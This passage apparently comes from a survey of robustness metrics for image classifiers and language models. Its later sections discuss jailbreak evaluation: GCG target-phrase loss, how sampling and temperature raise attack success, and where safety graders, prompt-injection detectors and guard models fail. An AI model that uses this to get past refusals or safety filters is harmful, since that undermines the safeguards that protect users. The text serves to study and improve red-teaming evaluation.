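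The error is in the step that introduces the constant. Averaging a function over Gaussian noise limits how fast the average can change as the point the noise is added to shifts. In GREAT Score, the noise is the image generator's random input, so the limit applies to shifts in that input, but the proof applies it to shifts in the generated image's pixels. A valid certificate would have to divide by the classifier's own sensitivity to pixel changes, but this one uses the same constant for every classifier.

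As supporting evidence, Li and colleagues compared the score with the size of the perturbations that Carlini and Wagner's attack found on 20 generated images. The score was lower for every image, but they used only one adversarially trained model.

A score without a guarantee could still rank models well. Li and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.6618 between GREAT Score and the RobustBench leaderboard on 17 CIFAR-10 models, though the scores in their table give about 0.62. The two rankings differ widely for some models. A model by Augustin and colleagues ranks 13th on the leaderboard but second by GREAT Score, with 0.569, while a more robust model by Gowal and colleagues scores only 0.124.

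Calibration, which means choosing how to turn the logits into outputs and at what temperature, raised the correlation to 0.8971. For each model, Li and colleagues ran Carlini and Wagner's attack on the generated images. They then searched temperatures from 0 to 2 for the one at which the scores best matched the order of the attack's perturbations. The table shows the best correlations they obtained with four output functions. A sigmoid maps each logit separately to the range from 0 to 1.

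| Output function | Correlation with RobustBench | Correlation with AutoAttack on generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | −0.50 | −0.53 |
| Sigmoid | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| Softmax, then sigmoid | −0.25 | −0.27 |
| Sigmoid, then softmax | 0.90 | 0.69 |

With ordinary softmax, more robust models tend to get lower scores. This fits Grabinski and colleagues' finding that adversarially trained models are usually less confident. The 0.90 comes from the best of four functions, each with its own tuned temperature, and Li and colleagues do not report testing on models that weren't used for tuning. Calibration also requires running the attack that the score was meant to make unnecessary.

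The ImageNet result is weaker evidence. Li and colleagues report the correlation as 0.8 in the text and 0.9 in a caption, and the scores in their table give 0.8. They tested only five models, and a random ordering of five would reach a correlation of at least 0.8 about 7% of the time.

The most defensible use of GREAT Score may be to compare groups of images on a single model. Li and colleagues scored six online services that guess a person's gender from a photograph. All six scored lower on faces with glasses; BetaFace, for example, scored 0.547 with glasses and 0.973 without. Square Attack confirmed the pattern on DeepFace, where accuracy under attack was 65.8% with glasses and 89.0% without. Comparing one service with another is much riskier, because nobody outside the companies knows how each one scales its outputs.

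### Yu and colleagues' largest change in output

The score that Yu and colleagues proposed, 1 divided by the largest change in output that an attacker can cause, needed a correction because it varied with logit scale. The corrected version drops softmax and turns the logits $z$ into probabilities as follows:

$$\tilde{z}_k = \frac{z_k}{\max_j |z_j|} + 1, \qquad P_k = \frac{\tilde{z}_k}{\sum_j \tilde{z}_j}$$

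The logits (5, 3, 1) and (500, 300, 100) both give probabilities of 0.42, 0.33 and 0.25, so temperature no longer matters. However, adding a constant to every logit still changes the probabilities. If the constant is 1,000, all three become almost exactly one third, and the score rises sharply because no perturbation can then change them much.

Yu and colleagues use gradient ascent to find the largest change, as an attack does, although they present the score as independent of any attack. If the search fails, the score is too high. The score did avoid the saturation that made PGD's results misleading. It gave a distilled CIFAR-10 network 60.5, close to the undefended network's 58.3 and far below the 182.6 of an adversarially trained one.

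Within each of three CIFAR-10 architectures, the score ranked the training methods in the same order as accuracy under attack. It was less reliable across architectures. An adversarially trained ResNet-18 kept 43.1% accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner loss and scored 162.7, while a simpler network kept 38.7% and scored 182.6. The score counts any change in the output, including changes that don't affect the decision, so it need not follow robust accuracy exactly.

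### Scoring the whole ranking of classes

Robust accuracy counts all errors equally. Brama, Dery and Grinshpoun (2022) argue in *Evaluation of Neural Networks defenses and attacks using NDCG and reciprocal rank* that mistaking a green snake for a green mamba is less serious than mistaking it for a baseball. To measure the difference, they use normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), a measure of how well search results are ranked.

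Their version treats the model's ranking of classes on the unaltered image as correct. Each class with a softmax probability of at least 0.01 gets a relevance $r$ in proportion to its rescaled logit, and all others get zero. The attacked image produces a new order, and its first $k$ places earn

$$\text{DCG}_k = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{2^{r_i} - 1}{\log_2(1 + i)}$$

where $r_i$ is the relevance of the class now in place $i$. Dividing by the same sum for the original order gives the NDCG, so an unattacked image scores 1 and a lower score means a stronger attack.

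In one of the paper's examples, a network classifies a photograph as a toy poodle with confidence 0.62 and a miniature poodle with confidence 0.37. The relevances of the two labels are 0.505 and 0.495. One-step FGSM swaps them, and the score for first place is 0.977. A targeted attack puts "snowmobile" first instead, and the score for first place is 0. The network's confidence in "snowmobile" is 0.005, compared with 0.566 for miniature poodle after FGSM, so FGSM would be the stronger attack according to ACAC.

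Temperature can change these scores because a class counts only if its softmax probability reaches the cut-off. The two poodle logits differ by 0.5, so at a temperature of 0.1 the miniature poodle's probability on the unaltered image falls to about 0.007, below the cut-off. Its relevance becomes zero, and FGSM's score for first place drops from 0.977 to 0 even though no decision changes. A cut-off based on logit ranks, such as the top five classes, would avoid this.

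Brama and colleagues tested five attacks on a VGG-19 network, using about 550 ImageNet images for each, and found that targeted attacks scored lower than untargeted ones. They interpreted the lower scores as a sign of greater strength. But the difference may only reflect what each attack has to achieve, since a targeted attack must reach a particular class, however unrelated to the image, while an untargeted one can stop at the nearest wrong class.

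Brama and colleagues also kept only successful attacks in this comparison, so the scores don't show how often each attack works. They say that their measures can't estimate a network's risk from unknown attacks. NDCG is better suited to describing how serious the errors are, after robust accuracy has measured how many there are. But "serious" here means far down the network's own list, so a scanner that mistakes a weapon for an umbrella may still score well if the network ranks the two close together.

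## Do losses and probabilities mislead in the same way for generative language models?

NDCG and the other measures discussed so far need a fixed list of classes. A generative language model writes free text, and an attack on it usually aims for an output that isn't on any such list, such as a useful answer to a request the model should refuse. Evaluators therefore rely on proxies for success, mainly the loss on a phrase that might open a compliant answer, the score a second model gives the finished answer, and the confidence the attacked model states in words.

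A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary and applies softmax. It then either takes the most probable token (greedy decoding) or draws one at random according to the probabilities (sampling). Each step is an ordinary classification, but whether an attack succeeds depends on the whole answer.

### The loss on an opening phrase

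Many white-box attacks on language models, including the widely used GCG, follow the loss on a target phrase, typically an agreeable opening line. For a prompt $x$ and a phrase with tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$, the loss is

$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(t_i \mid x, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

The loss $L$ is the cross-entropy summed over the phrase, so $e^{-L}$ is the probability that a model sampling at temperature 1 starts its response with exactly those words.

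A low loss makes the opening likely but doesn't cover the text that follows. The model may agree in its first line and refuse in its second, or go on to write something useless. A convincing fake news story could begin with the same words as an obvious joke. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that was asked for fake news and wrote an obviously joking headline about a pizza-powered Tesla, with a note that it was false.

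An attack can succeed even when the loss on its target phrase is high, because a compliant answer can open in many ways. Suppose the target phrase has a probability of 0.001, which is a loss of 6.9, but in 40% of its answers the model opens with other words and then complies. Someone who looked only at the loss would think this model was safe.

A prompt with a lower loss can even fail to produce the phrase itself when a prompt with a higher loss succeeds. Suppose a model uses greedy decoding and the phrase has ten tokens. With the first prompt, the opening token has a probability of 0.01 and a rival token has 0.95, while each of the other nine tokens has 0.99 given the phrase so far. The loss is 4.7, but the model starts with the rival token and never writes the phrase. With the second prompt, every token has a probability of 0.55. The loss is higher, at 6.0, but the model writes the whole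 phrase, because a token with more than half the probability is always the most probable one. Cross-entropy is inconsistent here in the same sense as in Tramèr and colleagues' work on classifiers.

Few studies have directly measured how well this loss predicts the final outcome. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) tracked the harmfulness of sampled answers during attacks. As GCG progressed, refusals became rarer, but the compliant answers did not become much more harmful. We would expect this from an objective that rewards only the opening of an answer. *GCG Attack On A Diffusion LLM* (2026) also reports erratic losses that did not match the model's output, though it covers only one model, of an unusual type.

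An evaluator can also measure the loss on the wrong phrase without noticing. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that mishandling one whitespace token in the target could cut GCG's success rate by 28% on Llama-2-7B. The attack then wastes optimization on suppressing an invisible token that the model strongly expects, so the model looks more robust than it is. On Llama-3.1-8B, the success rate ranged from 71% to 85% across reasonable choices of prompt template, token filter and numerical precision.

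Training can also make the loss a poor guide to whether the model complies. Beyer and colleagues warn that a model looks more robust if its adversarial training used prompts and target phrases from the data set later used to test it. Such a model may have learned mainly to avoid the target phrases, which raises the loss but still allows it to begin a compliant answer with other words.

### How grader error changes the success rate

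Evaluators usually check whether an attack achieved its goal by passing the finished answer to an automatic grader. Some graders only search for refusal phrases, while others are trained classifiers or language models prompted to judge harm. A classifier might give each answer a score from 0 to 1 and count the answer as harmful if the score is above 0.5.

Such a score is a softmax confidence or something very similar. A study that averages these scores would therefore report a different amount of harm if the temperature changed, even if every verdict stayed the same.

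Most studies count how many attacks a grader judges successful. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 papers on red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model produce harmful output). Of these, 66 reported an attack success rate and 21 reported a harm score. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none, so the choice of grader often determined what counted as success.

Wan and colleagues then ran eight graders on the same 1,040 answers, which two older models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, had given under GCG attack. The first author labelled every answer by hand and counted 48 successes. The table compares four of the graders with those labels.

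| Grader | Successes counted | Labelled successes missed | Successes wrongly added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 68 | 7 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 65 | 3 | 20 |
| HarmBench classifier | 33 | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 58 | 35 | 45 |

OpenAI Moderation's total of 58 successes is closer than Llama Guard 3's to the 48 labelled by hand, but only 13 of the 58 are among those 48. Its false positives and missed successes nearly cancel in the total, so a plausible success rate is little evidence that a grader works.

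The errors also fell unevenly on the two models, so the choice of classifier changed which model looked more vulnerable. The HarmBench classifier gave attack success rates of 4.4% on Llama-2 and 1.9% on Llama-3, while OpenAI Moderation gave 3.5% and 7.7%. Hand labeling gave 4.2% and 5.0%, too close to separate the models. OpenAI Moderation had wrongly flagged 34 of Llama-3's answers, 32 of which were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons.

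The cutoff matters too. One prompted judge rated answers from 1 to 5, and the success rate was 4.6% if a 3 was enough and 1.3% if only a 5 counted. Another used a scale from 0 to 10 and gave between 5.6% and 6.2% at every cutoff, because its scores clustered at the two ends. Scores like these make the cutoff unimportant without making the judge any more accurate. (The labels themselves come from one person applying one written criterion, so another annotator might have drawn the line elsewhere.)

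*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four graders with 6,642 human labels, covering five attacks and four models, and finds that on average the graders did only slightly better than chance. This is partly because people labelled only answers that another grader, StrongREJECT, had already scored above 0.5, which removed most of the obvious refusals that graders get right. In Wan and colleagues' unfiltered sample, all eight graders agreed on 928 of the 1,040 answers, but the other 112 contained 39 of the 48 successes. Graders can therefore agree on most answers and still be unreliable on those that determine the success rate.

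*A Coin Flip for Safety* proposes multiplying the reported success rate by the grader's precision, the share of flagged answers that really are harmful. (Its own totals leave StrongREJECT's precision unclear, because it counts 1,437 harmful answers and calls them 78% of the sample, when they would be 22%.) The correction removes false successes but doesn't restore the ones that the grader missed. A full correction also divides by recall, the share of harmful answers that the grader flags:

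$$\text{true rate} = \text{reported rate} \times \frac{\text{precision}}{\text{recall}}$$

The table above shows why recall matters. The hand-labelled success rate was 4.6%. Llama Guard 3 gave 6.3%, and multiplying by its precision brings this to 4.3%, close to the hand-labelled rate. The HarmBench classifier gave 3.2%, which was already too low, and the same correction lowers it further, to 2.6%.

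### Recalibrating a filter doesn't move its boundary

Developers also use classifiers as filters in front of a language model. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested filters that detect prompt injection, text that tries to override the developer's instructions to the model. The test included 1,472 harmless prompts, such as questions about security, that are hard to classify because they resemble attacks.

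Two of their detectors were overconfident, so they fitted a temperature to each on separate validation data, as Raina and colleagues did for text classifiers.

| Detector | Temperature | Calibration error before and after | False alarms on hard harmless prompts, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 | 2.02 | 0.01139, 0.00515 | 0.3825, 0.3825 |
| DistilBERT | 1.82 | 0.01137, 0.00487 | 0.4702, 0.4702 |

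Calibration error roughly halved, but not one false alarm disappeared, because a change of temperature never moves a prompt across the 0.5 boundary.

A detector can be well calibrated on ordinary data and still be confidently wrong on an important group of inputs. The calibration error was already about 0.01 before the fit, so it can't reflect the detector's mistakes on the hard prompts. In one training run, DeBERTa gave 32.1% of these harmless prompts an attack probability of at least 0.9.

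Contrary to what Shire and Kim argue, a recalibration that preserves the order of the scores could bring these prompts back below 0.5 if it also shifted the logits. That shift would be equivalent to raising the threshold, though, and would let some attacks through. Shire and Kim tried thresholds from 0 to 1 on the 872 hard prompts from public collections. If DeBERTa's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, had to stay at 0.95 or above on the ordinary test data, the lowest false-alarm rate averaged 0.226.

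Retraining can move the boundary, but not always where needed. After Shire and Kim added 419 harmless examples to the training data, DeBERTa's false-alarm rate on hard prompts they had written fell from 0.4813 to 0.0010. On prompts from public collections, it fell only from 0.3144 to 0.3101.

Their results also show why a grader's precision on one attack can't be assumed to hold for another. With the same detector and threshold, DeBERTa's precision fell from 0.893 when one input in ten was an attack to 0.070 when one in 1,000 was. A grader will likewise have lower precision on an attack that rarely succeeds, so an evaluator has to measure precision separately on the answers each attack produces.

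### Scores that change under paraphrase

Guard models are filters that check whether a prompt or an answer is safe. In an example from *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025), a guard model gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" a score of 0.41. Both are refusals, but the model classed the second as unsafe.

Researchers paraphrased answers and counted, for each of six guard models, how often at least one paraphrase changed the model's verdict. The verdict changed for less than 1% of the answers that a model had scored as confidently safe (0.75 or above), but for between 36% and 75% of those scored as confidently unsafe (0.25 or below). High confidence was therefore a good sign of stability only for "safe" verdicts. The "unsafe" percentages may rest on few answers, since several are round figures like 50.00% and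 75.00%. The measured rate of change also rises with the number of paraphrases.

Pinneri and Louizos found that calibrating a guard model after training can also reduce the variation among paraphrases. If the method is temperature scaling, this may improve only the scores. At a temperature of 2, scores of 0.98 and 0.41 become 0.88 and 0.45. The gap shrinks, but the model still classifies one refusal as safe and the other as unsafe.

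A drop in the rate of changed verdicts can also be misleading. When Pinneri and Louizos trained models to match the average score of each set of paraphrases, verdicts changed less often, but mainly because the models drifted towards calling everything safe. Their accuracy fell. A more cautious training target cut the larger Llama Guard model's average rate of changed verdicts from 44.5% to 24.7% and raised its accuracy from 72.5% to 74.5%.

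### Confidence stated in words

Users who can't see a model's probabilities can ask the model how sure it is. Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, define verbal confidence as a number, such as 80%, taken only from the model's written output.

No formula ties a language model's stated confidence to its answer. In a two-class classifier, softmax confidence in an answer can't fall below 0.5 without the answer changing. A language model can state 30% confidence and keep its answer, or change its answer and still state 90%. Under greedy decoding, multiplying all the model's logits by 100 would change neither the answer nor the stated confidence, so stated confidence passes the logit-scale test. Passing that test doesn't make it a measure of robustness.

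Obadinma and Zhu attacked stated confidence on three sets of questions, mainly with Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5. Two attacks were versions of TextFooler and TextBugger that used stated confidence in place of class probabilities. Two others made random typing errors or random word changes. All aimed to lower confidence while preserving the question's meaning, and the researchers separately recorded whether the answer changed. They asked for confidence in four ways, including once with the answer ("direct") and after every step of the reasoning ("multi-step"). These are results for random word changes on TruthfulQA, a set of general questions:

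| Model and prompt | Average confidence before | After | Correct answers that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, direct | 87.1% | 83.1% | 57.1% |
| Llama-3-8B, multi-step | 61.0% | 49.8% | 42.9% |
| GPT-3.5, direct | 94.1% | 93.4% | 21.6% |
| GPT-3.5, multi-step | 68.8% | 58.7% | 28.1% |

With the direct prompt, Llama-3-8B's stated confidence fell by only 4 points while more than half of its correct answers changed. With the multi-step prompt, confidence fell by 11 points and fewer correct answers changed. Measuring robustness by the drop in confidence would therefore make the model look more robust with the direct prompt, even though more of its correct answers changed. Averaged over both models, all three data sets and all four prompts, random word changes lowered confidence by 7.6 points and changed 42.0% of correct answers.

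Obadinma and Zhu also report that attacks changed up to 100% of originally correct answers, but that figure may come from very few questions. In one of the settings that reached 100%, the four attacks changed 14.3%, 28.6%, 85.7% and 100% of the correct answers. All four are multiples of one-seventh, so the model may have had only seven correct answers to change. Both main models are also several generations old, so newer ones may behave differently.

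Evaluators should report changed answers and reduced confidence separately, as Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) do in *ALIBI*, a study of language models that judge whether a file is malware. Their strict attack success rate counts only files whose verdict changes from "malicious" to "benign", and their soft rate also counts downgrades to "suspicious" or "unknown". They treat lower confidence in an unchanged verdict as a third outcome. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the attack changed the verdict to "benign" for 30 of 35 malicious files. With GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, it downgraded some verdicts and reduced confidence in those that stayed the same. A single average of confidence would combine missed malware and slightly less certain warnings in one number.

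### What carries over from classifiers

The checks for a failed attack on an image classifier also apply to language models with little change. An attack that stops too early or optimizes an unsuitable loss can miss compliant answers, just as it can miss images that a classifier would mislabel. An evaluator should grade the outputs from the whole run, since the prompt with the lowest loss may not be the one that worked.

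Temperature is different, because it can change what a language model does. Suppose a model's first token leads to a compliant answer with probability 0.1 and to a refusal with probability 0.9. The chance of at least one compliant answer in 50 samples is 99.5%. Halving the temperature lowers the probability of compliance per answer to 0.012, and the chance of at least one compliant answer in 50 to 46%. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* found that models that refuse a harmful request once do not reliably keep refusing when asked repeatedly. An evaluator therefore has to test the model at the temperature users get and with as many attempts as an attacker could make.

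The rule that attacks can only overestimate robustness doesn't hold for language models either. Every adversarial example against a classifier is a real error, so more attacks can only improve the estimate. But a grader that wrongly flags harmless answers can make a language model seem less robust than it is, and more attempts then make the estimate worse. If the grader wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless answers, independently of one another, an attack that samples 1,000 answers per request will appear to succeed on 63% of requests, even if the model never complies.

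*A Coin Flip for Safety* finds that this affects Best-of-N more than most other attacks. Best-of-N samples up to 10,000 answers per request. The paper recommends collecting several flagged answers for each request instead of accepting the first. A person should also read a sample of the answers that the grader didn't flag, because the flagged answers don't show how many successes the grader missed.
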